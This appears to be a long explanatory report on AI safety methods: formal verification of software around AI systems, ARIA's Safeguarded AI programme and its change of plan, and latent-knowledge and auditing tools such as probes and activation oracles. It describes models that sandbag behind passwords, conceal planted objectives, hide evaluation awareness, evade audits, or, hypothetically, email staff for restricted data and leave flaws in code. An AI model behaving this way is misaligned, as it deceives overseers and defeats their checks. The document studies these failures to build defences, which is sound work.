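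The red team first spent six weeks testing the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. For instance, they could take over the quadcopter in flight after commanding it to ignore its legitimate operator and crashing the operator's computer.

The researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved the code was memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that make a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or not properly authenticated, and that every valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. An enemy could still jam the radio, because the proof didn't cover messages that never arrived. The red team had another six weeks and failed to break in.

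In the next phase the researchers added unverified software, a camera application running on Linux. They put it in a separate partition of the quadcopter's mission computer under seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness. This time the red team started inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights. In six weeks they failed to get out of it or disrupt the vehicle. A full attack in mid-flight destroyed the camera application but did not affect any flight-critical function. The programme also ran flight and security tests on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in its handling.

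An AI model could take the place of the Linux partition. The proof of separation didn't assume that the software inside the partition was well-behaved, and the red team made that software misbehave. Six weeks of failed attacks don't prove that an attack is impossible, and a future AI system might be far better at attacking than the red team was. But the red team could look for mistakes in the assumptions that the proofs relied on, so the two kinds of evidence support each other.

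Errors tend to turn up in what a proof leaves out or assumes. The compiler CompCert translates programs into machine code and has a proof that its translation is faithful. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part the proof had not covered and in its model of the hardware, while six years of processor time uncovered no wrong translations by the verified part. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a similar pattern in lean-zip, a library for compressed files. Its proofs covered compression and decompression but not the module that reads the archive's headers, which used a file size that an attacker could set without checking it. Another bug was in the software that runs every program written in lean-zip's language. All the proofs had assumed that this software was correct.

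### Proofs for 123 libraries

For a long time, proofs took so much work that engineers used them only for small, critical pieces of software. According to Fisher and colleagues, the seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof about 480,000. The proof took 11 person-years, and the team spent another nine on its tools. Fisher and colleagues advised engineers to verify only the most important code, and to write it together with its proof instead of verifying existing programs.

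AI has weakened the case for that advice. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties for 123 existing libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

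The researchers began with existing fuzz tests and restated each test's pass condition as a mathematical property. The compiled program had to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the trusted core of a proof assistant called Rocq checked them. Reports of their total length range from 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) to a billion (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). The length hardly affects how far people can trust the proofs, because they rely on the checker instead of reading the proofs themselves.

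The verifier rose from fuzzing at level 4 or 5 to proof at level 9 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scales, while the specification stayed at level 3. This is a good example of a partial success that outsiders can use. Claude also found and patched bugs in the process, and Anthropic has invited others to check a selection of proofs and supporting material.

The guarantees are much narrower than the phrase "123 safe libraries" implies. They apply to 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, and other parts may still contain bugs. Each proof is about a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V, a family of processor designs. A program can also satisfy the no-crash property and still give wrong answers. For example, a decompression program could return the wrong file every time without crashing.

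Some of these limits are already easing. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented an end-to-end proof for a Linux program on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model but much more widely used.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI takes over the work of proving, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. A careless choice can make a proof worthless. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

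### Can anyone specify the dangerous behaviour?

Unlike sorting, harm is not easy to specify properly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the methods that work for software cannot give strong guarantees about AI systems acting in the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even if they did, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get.

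Engineers could plausibly prove that a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, because this only requires comparing sequences. Proving that it will never make *any* harmful sequence is harder, because they would have to predict what an unfamiliar molecule does in a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one group of biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

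Safety is even harder to specify for a general-purpose chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule against harmful advice, and acknowledge that whether advice does harm can depend on countless facts about the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could instead restrict something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system under pressure to meet that restriction may find ways to do so while still giving harmful advice.

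They still don't conclude that the agenda is hopeless. Their simplest reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that an uncertain model produces a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, but the model can include a range of possible actions, and the proof can require safety for all of them. This is sound, but the guarantee may become too weak to be useful, as it did when a 1% doubt outweighed a one-in-a-million proof. If the range includes everything people might do, few useful actions will meet the safety requirement.

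Another reply is that an AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist without anyone being able to inspect it.

The dangerous system might hold its knowledge in a form that people can't read. It also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan.

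Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over testing because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

Steve Omohundro, one of the framework's co-authors, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points. In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepted that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but expected AI systems to become much more mathematically sophisticated. The 123 libraries support that expectation for software. They don't resolve Dickson's objection, because the project had to model a processor and an operating system, which both follow rules that people wrote. Omohundro has made a similar distinction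 elsewhere, noting that effective verification techniques already exist for software, operating systems and chips, and treating the AI and social levels separately.

### What the proofs leave open about the model

A proof about the software around a model gives no information about the model's goals or honesty. Similarly, the HACMS researchers left the Linux partition untrustworthy but made that matter less. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety, and thinks building such software instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive.

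A component proof reduces risk more when more of the model's influence passes through that component. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proved statements to a library. Almost all of that system's influence passes through a checker. By contrast, a chatbot that advises a government minister exerts its influence through conversation, so a proof about file controls does not limit what the minister does next.

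Most agents fall somewhere in between. The agent that can't open the payroll records may still be able to email someone in the payroll department and ask for the figures with a plausible excuse. If it is also allowed to write software, it could leave a flaw in a program that someone else will run with wider permissions. Neither action violates the specification, so even a flawless proof doesn't prevent either. Developers can get more safety from the same proof by withholding permissions that let the agent bypass the proved component, but the agent can then do less of the work they wanted it for.

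## What survived when the Safeguarded AI programme changed its plan?

A safety proof would remove much more risk if a powerful AI system could affect the world only through components the proof covers. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to make this practical. By May 2026 it had cancelled one of the programme's three areas, redirected another and stopped relying on the international agreement central to the programme's safety strategy.

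### The 2024 design

Dalrymple (2024) proposed in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper". For an electricity grid, for example, experts and AI assistants would write the world model and the specification. Developers would adapt a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, into a controller that is easier to verify. The grid's operator would install the controller only with a checked proof that it meets the specification.

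The specification might require that the controller have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A blackout that would have happened anyway therefore doesn't count against the controller.

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, divided the work into three technical areas, each of which would answer a common doubt.

| Area | What it would produce | Doubt it would answer | What it needed from the other areas |
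|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling (at first called "scaffolding") | A language for world models and specifications, software to store them, and a proof checker | Nobody can specify safety in the real world | Requirements from future users |
| Machine learning | AI that helps to write world models, finds proofs and trains verifiable controllers | Verified systems can't compete economically | The language and the checker, plus performance tests from the applications teams |
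| Applications | Products in use in a few industries | Nobody would choose verified systems | Tools from both other areas |

Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

The areas depended on each other more than this implies. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for a non-profit organisation to run the machine-learning work, set out a schedule that linked them. The new organisation would approve the requirements for the toolkit's software by May 2026. The theorists would hand over a full definition of the language in September 2026, and the programmers would finish a year later and pass the code to the machine-learning organisation to maintain. The applications teams would deliver products by the end of 2027. If the machine-learning organisation failed,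 the toolkit would lose an important customer and its maintainer.

ARIA did keep the two areas apart in one respect. It made the tooling open-source by default, partly so that rivals could one day check each other's safety proofs, but it wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure facility because the methods could also help people misuse AI.

### Why the gatekeeper needed an agreement

A gatekeeper offers little protection from developers who don't use one. Dalrymple hoped the research would persuade the main AI powers to use the most capable AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. They might agree if those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would.

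Dalrymple tested this hope with a simplified game between two players racing to develop AI. Each chooses safe design or mainstream AI. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of a catastrophic accident, compared with 0.6% for safe design. However, a player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival has only a 5% chance of winning the race. Safe design earns about 17% of mainstream AI's economic value for ten years, after which the restriction ends. An accident is worth 0, and winning with mainstream AI without an accident is worth 1. The table gives each choice's expected value to the player who makes it.

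| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so both outcomes are stable. If *p* is the probability that the rival chooses safe design, a player should choose it too when

0.66*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) > 0.51*p* + 0.28(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 57%. Dalrymple intended these figures to describe the world after a successful programme. Even then, a player who thought the rival only 50% likely to cooperate would do better with mainstream AI. Good research could make an agreement possible, but the players would still have to trust each other enough to keep it.

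### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had reserved £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, for the machine-learning organisation. It had also paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, according to ARIA's funding page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*.

ARIA stopped the competition before choosing a winner. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the abilities the new organisation would have spent two years developing. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that they would probably choose no team at all. ARIA's chief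 technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

ARIA then cancelled the next funding round for physical systems such as grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out.

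Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave two reasons for the redesign in a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. A timely international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The £18 million was a large addition, since the whole 2025 call for the toolkit's software and interfaces was worth £14.2 million, according to *ARIA*, a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect.

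The two reasons are connected, because faster AI progress leaves governments less time to negotiate before people can get dangerous AI without a gatekeeper. But if AI progress had been the only problem, ARIA could have kept the gatekeeper goal and used other companies' models to pursue it.

### What kept its value

The tooling kept most of its value because a proof checker is useful whoever finds the proofs. It becomes more useful as proofs get easier to produce, because there are more of them to check. ARIA widened the toolkit's purpose from controllers of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Ammann also wants to rebuild the infrastructure with AI agents as its main users. Many agents would explore possible proofs in parallel, and a database would store a theorem only if its proof passed the checker.

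The programme's open-source code also lost the organisation that would have maintained it. Ammann lists the code's maintenance, documentation and governance among the programme's unsolved problems. This matters because the programme ends in 2027, and outsiders can't rely for long on security software that nobody updates.

The machine-learning work is a more complicated case, because automated proof search had become more useful but ARIA no longer needed to pay a separate team to develop it. Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for finding proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Eleven months after the November interview, Anthropic announced Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries.

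That reasoning doesn't cover everything in the cancelled area. Training a neural network to control a grid verifiably is a different task from proving that a compression library won't crash. Ammann acknowledges that a direct proof of such a controller's stability may be out of reach. One alternative is a neural certificate, a learned mathematical function whose existence guarantees the desired property. A simple program can check the certificate. The new toolkit would store these certificates, but better general-purpose models don't ensure that anyone will produce them for a real grid.

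ARIA also gave up its plan for a new non-profit, which it had required to have world-class cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. Faster AI progress doesn't replace such an institution, and arguably makes it more valuable. Another part of the original machine-learning area, a process for the people affected to decide which risks are acceptable, continues as part of the tooling work.

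The applications work was meant to lead to products with proofs, which now depend on later funding or on other organisations, but some of what the teams learned could still be useful. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced nine teams in the first phase, and ARIA let the existing projects run to their scheduled end. One team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. A drug company could use such models even if nobody ever proves an AI controller safe. Ammann still names energy and supply chains as possible targets once the tools improve.

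The change of plan set back the gatekeeper most, but only as a worldwide rule. A grid operator could still require a verified controller and benefit from it, whatever other countries did. The controller would make the operator safer from its own AI system, but not from anyone else's.

### The new plan and its results

The new applications area begins with security software. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that AI helps attackers and defenders about equally in finding bugs, but defenders also need time to install the fixes. A proof could rule out a whole class of bugs before an attacker looks for them. Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, partly because software projects give quicker feedback than physical ones.

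ARIA's 2026 call offered £20 million for teams working in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the team uses the last week to study the results and choose its next target. ARIA prefers projects in which early targets are useful by themselves and prepare the team for harder ones. For SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote servers, the minimum would be verified code for reading incoming messages, setting up the connection and checking the user's identity. A more ambitious team would add code that carries several channels over one connection, and the final goal would be a complete replacement server.

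Ammann describes three ways in which the programme could have an effect:

- **Direct impact:** the funded teams produce verified systems that users can compare with what they already have.
- **Ecosystem impact:** researchers and companies use the open-source toolkit to build things that ARIA didn't fund.
- **Discursive impact:** working examples change what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is possible.

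Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. That is plausible for a toolkit, but it makes the programme hard to judge by 2027. Direct impact is the easiest kind to measure, since a red team either breaks a component or fails to.

By November 2026 ARIA had announced £22 million for eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had planned to start the first projects on 1 September, which would put the first red-team attacks in October. The work should continue until late 2027.

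Most of the results the programme has delivered are earlier and more modest. They include the supply-chain models and theoretical work such as Capucci and Myers's rules for combining guarantees. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some theory projects as closed and others as active. It still described the definition of the toolkit's language as an intended output, although the 2025 schedule had promised it for that month.

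The red team's attacks may expose gaps in the specifications and threat models, but spending more on proof search won't close those gaps. Ammann acknowledges that writing good specifications for real systems "remains genuinely hard", and ARIA intends part of the toolkit to help people examine specifications and find hidden assumptions in them.

### Was the safety goal served, postponed or replaced?

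The 2024 thesis combined two safety goals. People would use powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and the resulting systems would help defend society against any rogue AI. The second goal survives in the new emphasis on resilience. If the funded teams succeed, an AI system that tries to break into a hospital or a power company will find fewer weaknesses.

This would be a real but limited contribution. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from "pure cyber" attacks, which don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. On that estimate, even perfect proofs for all the world's software wouldn't prevent most of the present cost. A rogue AI could also use methods the proofs didn't cover, so the "pure cyber" share might shrink as software became more secure.

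The gatekeeper goal has arguably been postponed. Ammann wants proofs that organisations can check without trusting one another or revealing secrets, and rival governments would need something similar to enforce an agreement. Influencing the debate might also revive interest in such an agreement. In Dalrymple's game, evidence that verified systems were profitable would make safe design less costly, and visible adoption might convince each player that the other would choose it.

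But ARIA has replaced the goal in its present plans. Ammann names no condition under which the programme would return to seeking an agreement, and the cybersecurity teams can succeed completely without an agreement. A verified firewall doesn't restrict which models a developer may train or release. The projects on containing AI agents come closer to the original idea, but they can protect only the organisations that choose to use them.

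The new plan also depends more on how other companies' models turn out. A proof checker can't detect whether a model has helped write a misleading specification. Ammann therefore leaves open whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

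## What are latent-knowledge methods worth when they work only in restricted settings?

A model may notice a flaw in a specification and keep quiet about it, and a proof checker can't detect this. Information that a model has and uses internally but doesn't report is called latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows, and wanted a method that would work however the model thought. Later researchers dropped that requirement and measured what they could achieve in easier settings. Their methods can help an auditor find things a model conceals, but they don't yet justify much confidence in a model when the auditor finds nothing.

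### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the room and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. If the actions would swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the video will look just as good.

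The predictor must represent the swap in some form, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple scenarios where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

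Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor knows into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If the vault contains a convincing fake and we ask whether the diamond is there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

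The training data can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because both give the same answer to every question that people can answer correctly. Mistakes in the data make training favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 scenarios and the video fools them in ten, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 990.

Better data doesn't remove the problem, because a reporter can match even the best labels by simulating the best-informed person available. It will then fail wherever the predictor knows more than that person. Suppose the vault's software has 100 weaknesses, and a person exploits number 9 and then labels the result. A reporter that simulates an observer who thought only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 would get the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 would match every label and still miss an attack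 based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants might teach people some of that physics, but the predictor may learn it from data faster than people can learn it by doing science.

### Why the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible predictor for which the method would fail. One plausible counterexample is enough to make the builder start over, even if that predictor is unlikely.

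They set this standard because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. They also expected to make faster progress by studying simple imaginary cases than by running experiments. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* restricts the questions that the reporter must answer honestly to unambiguous ones about familiar things, such as whether a diamond is in a room. It says there is a good chance that this would be enough to use powerful AI safely. It also says the search for a method should help even if it fails, because experimenters can decide what to measure once they know how a method could break. Later experiments restricted much more than the kind of question.

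### Easy questions with known answers

A reporter trained on easy questions might also be honest about hard ones, though nothing guarantees it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the model learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

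They then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the model's own answers were unreliable.

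The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, while one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79, so it recovered

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53),

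or about three quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

Some results were weaker than the average, and on one set of science questions the same method recovered only 40% of the gap. Probes also had to read the network's middle layers, because probes on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's answers. More encouragingly, the method recovered a larger share of the gap in more capable models.

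Mallen and colleagues could score the probes only because they already knew the answers to the hard questions. Their experiment shows that a probe can find knowledge a model doesn't report, but not that a probe would find knowledge no person has.

### Several measurements, some of them false

People who can't verify an outcome may still have several measurements of it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) assumes that these measurements are reliable in a known set of easy cases and may be false elsewhere. It models the vault with short computer programs in which a robber and a protector change a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check whether the list contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as one, and something that prints as "Diamond". In one hard case, the diamond is gone, but a rock passes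 the hardness check and rewritten code makes the other two checks pass.

A detector has to rank real successes above fake ones without any labels that distinguish them. One technique uses disagreement between the measurements. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, someone may have tried to tamper with them and failed. A probe trained to recognise failed tampering may also recognise successful tampering.

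| Dataset | What people want to know | Measurements | Techniques that beat simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Three |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Whether an edited version contains joy, predictions and a film reference | Two |
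| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of test cases | None |

The techniques did worse than the baselines on the last dataset, which is the closest to a problem developers face. One reason is that the models could barely predict the test results. Another may be that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in that dataset, which removes the clue the disagreement technique needs.

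Roger and colleagues drew on mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's idea of flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. But they used fixed examples, so their results don't show whether a detector would still work against a model that learns to avoid it.

### Consistency without labels

In the vault, the trouble starts with labels that people supply. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without them, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two add up to one. If the probe gives the statement probability *p* and its negation probability *q*, training minimises

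(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second penalises low confidence. The second term is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Truth isn't the only property that satisfies the consistency condition. A probe that tracks what most people believe could also satisfy it, giving 1 to "the diamond is safe" and 0 to "the diamond is not safe" after the diamond has gone. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made this objection in 2023. They proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition, and ran experiments in which the method found another prominent feature instead of knowledge. Consistency therefore doesn't rule out the human simulator.

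In Mallen and colleagues' tests on the quirky models, consistency probes recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This removes much of the method's appeal, which was that it could be trained on questions nobody can label. Varied wording also cut the recovered share on one model from 67% to about zero, while the best method with labels lost only four percentage points. In the method's favour, its probes rarely learned to reproduce Bob's answers.

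Neither easy questions nor consistency has since produced a dependable method. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on datasets that represent three realistic difficulties. Combining methods sometimes helped, but no technique reliably did well on all three.

### Finding planted secrets

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the auditing game, in which some researchers train a model to have an objective and conceal it, and others try to discover it. Because the first group knows the objective, researchers can measure whether an audit works.

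Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the game harder by adding innocent models designed to look guilty. A red team trained two models to sandbag, that is, to hide an ability by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three innocent models, and could add odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to any of the five. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It caught one, missed the other and accused all three innocent models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it was allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all five.

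Deception probes correctly identified one sandbagging model, but unusual behaviors also triggered them, and the blue team struggled to judge when to trust the results.

In the game, training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. This sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. But a developer can use it to help assess how dangerous a model's abilities are without knowing whether the model was hiding them. However, performance may be easier to restore in models trained with passwords than in models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

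*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of tools on three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second obeys an encoded instruction without revealing it. The third adapts its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess each secret.

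The best tools worked only with the text of the conversation. The auditor could begin the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish the sentence, or have the model write the user's side of the conversation. These methods raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but were much less effective for the secret word. Tools that read the model's activations usually helped, but less.

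A tool can read a secret from a model's activations only while the model is using the secret. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so auditors may learn more by reading its activations during ordinary tasks that depend on the secret.

Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to find. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without any unrelated conversations. This left such clear traces in the activations that the tools looked far too effective on the secret-word model, so the researchers added ten times as many unrelated examples. Even in the final version, the auditor knew that the model had a secret and what kind it was, though a real auditor may know neither.

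### Asking questions about activations

Researchers have to choose the one question a probe will answer before they train it, but they can ask an activation oracle any question in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one by training a copy of the model they wanted to study to read the original's activations. They inserted the activations into the copy's prompt, along with a question about them. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting nearby words, but none came from a model that keeps secrets.

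The oracle still found some of the secrets that Cywiński and colleagues had planted. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

Other researchers soon had trouble using it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by Arya Jakkli and colleagues, reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. When the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Some apparent successes came from what the researchers call text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that. Anyone who could read the text might have given the same answers.

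Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced part of the problem to how people read the answers. On a test for flattery, an oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy was 50%. But the relative strength of "Yes" and "No" inside the oracle gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle held useful information that its plain-language answers left out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also compares the strength of the oracle's two possible answers, in this case to find out whether a model believes it is being tested. It asks the question with the options in both orders because the oracle may favour the one listed last.

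Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, which made their oracles' answers more specific and reduced fabrication, though it is still common. Their simplest remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this filter raised accuracy from 46.6% on all items to 94.3% on the answers it kept, but it kept answers for only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, an auditor would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and no answer for the other 806, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong without the filter.

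Asking an oracle how sure it is does not seem to be a good substitute. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is right, and reports the same problem in oracles.

An oracle can also miss something that is present. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that, after further training, failed to name a particular concept. An ordinary oracle could still recover the concept, and a simple classifier could find it inside the failing oracle. The failing oracles were usually confident, so an auditor would have had no warning.

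A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, reduces the dependence on human answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both score higher when the reconstruction is closer. This rewards descriptions that carry information about the activation, whether or not a person would have believed them, so it weakens the incentive that produces a human simulator. But it doesn't reward truth directly, so a false detail can survive if it doesn't spoil the reconstruction.

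Automated auditors with natural language autoencoders did better than auditors without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to the model's training data. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

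### What can an auditor do with the answers?

Several of these tools have some standalone value. Their inventors have released much of the code and many of the models, so outsiders can use them, and a secret they uncover is useful even if nobody solves ELK. The requirement they meet least well is that users know the tools' limits.

This matters less when a tool finds something, because the auditor can check it. If an oracle gives the word "moon", the auditor can check whether the model's hints fit that word. If an oracle suggests that a model favours a certain supplier, the auditor can test the model on purchases in which that supplier is the worst choice. An invented answer then wastes a few hours of the auditor's time but needn't mislead anyone.

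A clean audit result is harder to use than a flag. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a harmful hidden aim, and that an audit flags 60% of these models and 10% of the others. A flagged model then has a 40% chance of having such an aim, which is enough to justify a closer look. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance. But if models with hidden aims can always evade the audit, a model that passes has an 11% chance, so passing provides no reassurance. The auditor may have no way to tell which case applies.

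Developers can therefore use the tools to decide where to investigate, but shouldn't remove other safeguards because an audit found nothing.

### Do the methods fail exactly where people need them?

One view is that restricted methods will fail when they are needed. Every scored experiment relied on someone who knew the right answer, but ELK matters most when nobody does. A model that conceals something on purpose may also look for gaps in what the tools can read, and the red team's success with double negatives suggests that such gaps exist.

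The objection is strong against any claim that the methods could support a guarantee. In the vault example, a probe that has been right about every question people can check may still be a human simulator.

The objection to restricted methods is weaker when they are used in audits, because people can often confirm an answer they would never have found. Nobody can inspect every wire in the vault, for example, but if a reporter reports that the camera is showing a recording, someone can go and look. Restricted methods can help with the many facts that people don't know but could check once they knew where to look. They can't be trusted on facts that people couldn't confirm even then, or could confirm only after the damage was done.

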